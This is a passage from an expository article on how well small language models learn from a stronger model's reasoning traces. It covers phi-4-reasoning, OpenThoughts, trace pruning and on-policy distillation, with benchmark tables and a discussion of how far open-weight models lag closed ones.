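DeepSeek's paper doesn't compare the students with their base models before distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the gap they closed. That share can be calculated from Microsoft's experiment with phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already outscored GPT-4o on some tests.

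Abdin and colleagues created phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning phi-4 on more than 1.4 million responses from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, totalling 8.3 billion tokens. They looked for questions at the edge of phi-4's ability. When a question had no verified answer, they took the most common answer from a strong model and checked how often a weaker model agreed with it. They then used a short round of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems to produce a second student, phi-4-reasoning-plus.

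| Test | phi-4 | phi-4-reasoning | -plus | o3-mini | Gap closed by traces | Gap closed by -plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 83.5 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 90% | 84% |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 62.3 | 83.4 | 84.9 | 91.5 | 72% | 77% |
| ArenaHard (judged chat) | 68.1 | 73.3 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 38% | 79% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 71.5 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 35% | 57% |
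| Kitab, precision with text supplied | 88.5 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 96% | 93% |
| Kitab, precision from memory | 19.3 | 23.2 | 27.6 | 37.9 | 21% | 45% |

In mathematics, the report gives phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 as at least 50 points but omits its exact starting score. On that test, phi-4-reasoning scored 63.1 and o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, scored 82.5. Based on these figures, the student closed between 72% and 76% of the gap, and the second student closed about 94%. Leaked questions can't explain these results, because the competition took place after Microsoft had finished collecting its training data. The scores are noisy, though, and o3-mini's ranged from 70% to 100% over 50 runs.

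Most of these shares are larger than the 17% to 34% of the gap to GPT-4 that the first Orca closed. The comparison is rough because phi-4 was a far stronger starting point than LLaMA and the tests differ.

The gains shrink when a model must recall facts from memory. In the Kitab benchmark, models list books that meet given conditions, such as those Isabel Allende wrote between 2000 and 2010. When the prompt supplied the relevant text, phi-4-reasoning was almost as precise as its teacher, o3-mini. From memory, it closed only a fifth of the gap in precision, and the share of correct books it listed fell from 8.2% to 4.9%. The teacher listed only 4.2%, so the formula would count this decline as closing 83% of the gap. The student seems to have learned from o3-mini to list few books, whereas GPT-4o listed 20.3% of the correct ones.

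Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found the same division in a smaller student. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 100,000 traces. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 4.3 to 38.4, while MMLU fell from 73.2 to 72.5 and one measure of truthfulness fell from 37.1 to 32.6. Longer traces have done little to change Gudibande and colleagues' argument that knowledge has to come from the base model.

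### Unfamiliar tasks

Both of Microsoft's student models improved by 30 to 60 points on three kinds of problem that the training didn't target: planning the shortest route through a set of cities, satisfying a list of logical conditions, and scheduling a meeting. In one example, the model correctly found that 14:10 on Monday was the earliest time that week when ten people could attend a 90-minute meeting with ten-minute buffers. Abdin and colleagues take such results as a sign that reasoning is a transferable skill. Their training data did include logical puzzles, so the tasks weren't wholly unfamiliar, but practice on similar questions doesn't easily explain gains this large.

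All three tasks can be solved by reasoning in text alone. Agent tasks, in which a model must act, look at the result and act again, are a harder test. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter students trained on reasoning traces, one of them DeepSeek's, on nine sets of agent tasks, and neither scored above 3% on any set. A model of the same size trained for software engineering scored about 15% on two of the nine, so size alone doesn't explain the low scores. Training on reasoning traces may not have harmed these students, since their base models might have done no better, but it didn't teach them to act as agents.

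### How many traces a student needs

Estimates of the number of traces a student needs run from a thousand to more than a million. The s1 project fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 traces chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a series of open datasets, the last with 1.2 million traces. The table combines their results with DeepSeek's and those of Hwang and colleagues, who trained some of their students on s1's traces.

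| Student | Traces | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 31.8 |
| | 114,000 | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| | 1 million | 60.7 | 47.0 |
| | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,000 (s1) | 42.2 | 57.4 |
| | 100,000 | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,000 (s1) | 64.4 | 62.0 |
| | 800,000 (DeepSeek) | 72.6 | 62.1 |

Different teams ran these tests, so small differences mean little. The 7-billion-parameter student needed hundreds of thousands of traces to do well, while the 32-billion-parameter student got most of the improvement from 1,000. On GPQA, using 800,000 traces instead of 1,000 made no measurable difference. The newer Qwen3 model is only slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, yet it did far better with 1,000 traces than the older model did with 17,000. These results fit the view that traces mainly teach a model to use what it already knows.

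The number of traces doesn't explain all of the gain for the 7-billion-parameter student either. The last dataset was only a fifth larger than the one before, but it raised the AIME score by eight points. Guha and colleagues had run more than 1,000 experiments to improve the recipe, most with 31,600 examples. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question helped a good deal. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than drawing them from many, and discarding answers that failed a check didn't help significantly. QwQ-32B was also a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the tests.

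Their best student, OpenThinker3-7B, beat DeepSeek's student of the same size on 11 of 12 tests. It lost only on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, by 10.2 to 12.4. Guha and colleagues put OpenThinker3-7B's lead on GPQA at 20.5 points, but that depends on a score of 33.2 for DeepSeek's student. DeepSeek reported 49.1, which would cut the lead to less than five points. The two scores for the same model on the same test differ by 16 points, which is a good reason not to trust any estimate of the gap closed that mixes figures from different teams.

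### How much of each trace a student needs

A 9,000-token trace contains many digressions, some of which may be useless for training. Hwang and colleagues tested this by splitting each trace into steps at the blank lines and keeping only some of the steps. They kept up to 200 steps from each s1 trace. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH.

| Student and traces | Complete | Beginning only | End only | Both ends |
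|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, s1 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, s1 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, OpenThoughts | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, OpenThoughts | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Each student scored slightly higher with the middle of the traces removed. The researchers conclude that middle steps are largely redundant and that a model can fill them in using its existing knowledge. They also had language models label the steps. Most of the planning was at the beginning and most of the conclusions were at the end, while the middle was mainly deduction with a fair amount of backtracking.

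The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, because the method removed only about 20% of the tokens and the gains are tiny. The average s1 trace has 234 steps, so it lost 34, and traces with 200 or fewer lost none. Most of the largest student's improvement comes from AIME, where its rise of 4.4 points is little more than one problem in 30. Training also cut off the "complete" s1 traces at 20,000 tokens, so the longest ones lost their endings, which the shortened versions kept. Some of the benefit may therefore come from restoring the conclusion rather than from removing the middle.

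How a trace is shortened matters much more than whether it is shortened. Keeping the same number of steps but choosing them at random lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's average on s1's traces from 63.9 to 58.2. When Claude rewrote the reasoning at about half its length, the 32-billion-parameter student's AIME score fell much more, from 64.4 to 33.3. When Gemini did the rewriting, it fell to 17.8. Both models had instructions to keep every essential step and the conclusion, and a human reader might well have preferred their versions. As in the experiments with shuffled and truncated reasoning, the student depends on how one step leads to the next, and paraphrasing seems to disrupt that. Weaker students also gained little or nothing from the cuts, presumably because they couldn't fill in what was missing.

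Another way to measure the need for long reasoning is to stop a model early and make it answer. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, did this with Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored 91.6% with 1,024 tokens of reasoning and 94.5% with 8,192. On Dolci Math, a harder set, it scored 13.2% with 1,024 tokens, 23.3% with 4,096 and 34.2% with 8,192.

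They then trained the model to give the same answer from part of a trace as a frozen copy of it gave from the whole. With a limit of 128 tokens, its GSM8K score rose from 26.3% to 63.5%. With the full 8,192, it dropped by a point on GSM8K and by ten points on Dolci Math. So most of a trace is dispensable on easy problems, but the later reasoning does real work on hard ones. (The teacher here was no stronger than the student, so this saves computation and can't close a gap.)

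### Feedback on the student's own attempts

Even with excellent traces, the student always predicts the next token of the teacher's text during fine-tuning. At test time, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If the student makes a kind of arithmetic error that the teacher never makes, no trace will show how to recover from it.

On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write. Its loss applies the reverse divergence that Tang and Yang used to the student's own responses:

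$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim P_S}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_S(\cdot\mid q,r_{<t})\,\|\,P_T(\cdot\mid q,r_{<t})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $r$ is the response, which the student $P_S$ generates. In ordinary fine-tuning, the teacher $P_T$ generates it. Suppose the student has just written 7 × 8 = 54. A good teacher will give a high probability to a next word such as "wait", and the loss pushes the student towards it. Each position also carries more information than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the teacher scores the whole vocabulary. Experiments that compare the two methods usually change both the source of the response and the amount of information per position.

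*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* makes the clearest direct comparison. It found that feedback on the student's own attempts closed about ten times as much of the gap as fixed traces did. The advantage may not be that large in general, because fixed traces worked far better for DeepSeek's and Microsoft's students.

Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it usually gives each attempt a single score. Hwang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 both ways. It averaged 51.2 on three tests with right-or-wrong rewards and 61.2 with token-by-token feedback from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The training questions differed, so we can't attribute the whole ten-point difference to the richer feedback. Leaving the middle fifth of the steps out of the loss raised the average with token-by-token feedback to 63.4.

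Training on fixed traces also works well when followed by training on the student's own attempts. Traces raised the AIME 2025 score of Microsoft's second student by more than 50 points, and just 90 steps of reinforcement learning then added 15. Its programming scores didn't improve in the second stage, because the reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a model with about 4 billion parameters. Distilled traces raised its AIME score from 10.0 to 43.3, and preference training on its own attempts raised it to 50.0.

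Token-by-token feedback favours developers who own both models, since outsiders usually see only the teacher's text.

### The lag of open models

If reasoning traces can close three-quarters of a gap on a mathematics competition, distillation might explain why open-weight models, which anyone can download, stay fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, though the margins of error overlap.

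This is a useful measure of how far apart the models are but a poor one of what distillation contributed, because the developers of open models also pretrain their own base models, collect their own data and run their own reinforcement learning. R1's most striking gains in mathematics, for example, came from rewards for correct answers rather than from a stronger model's traces. Companies also adopt each other's published methods. Much of the distillation that these developers report uses one of their own models as the teacher.

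The lag in months also depends on how fast the closed models improve. If they improved half as fast, an eight-point gap would correspond to about eight months instead of four, even if the open models were no worse.

It is also hard to find a developer that has had no help from other models. DeepSeek says it pretrained the base model behind R1 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. To isolate the effect of deliberate distillation, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without another company's text, and publish both results.

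Microsoft says that, unlike with phi-4-reasoning, it used no third-party distillation for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it released in June 2026. If so, a company with enough money, data and computing power can build a reasoning model without deliberately training it on a competitor's output, though distillation might have made the model cheaper or better. The claim doesn't rule out Microsoft's own models as teachers, or model-written text that reached the training data through the web. For a small laboratory, a thousand good traces may still be the only affordable way to get a reasoning model.
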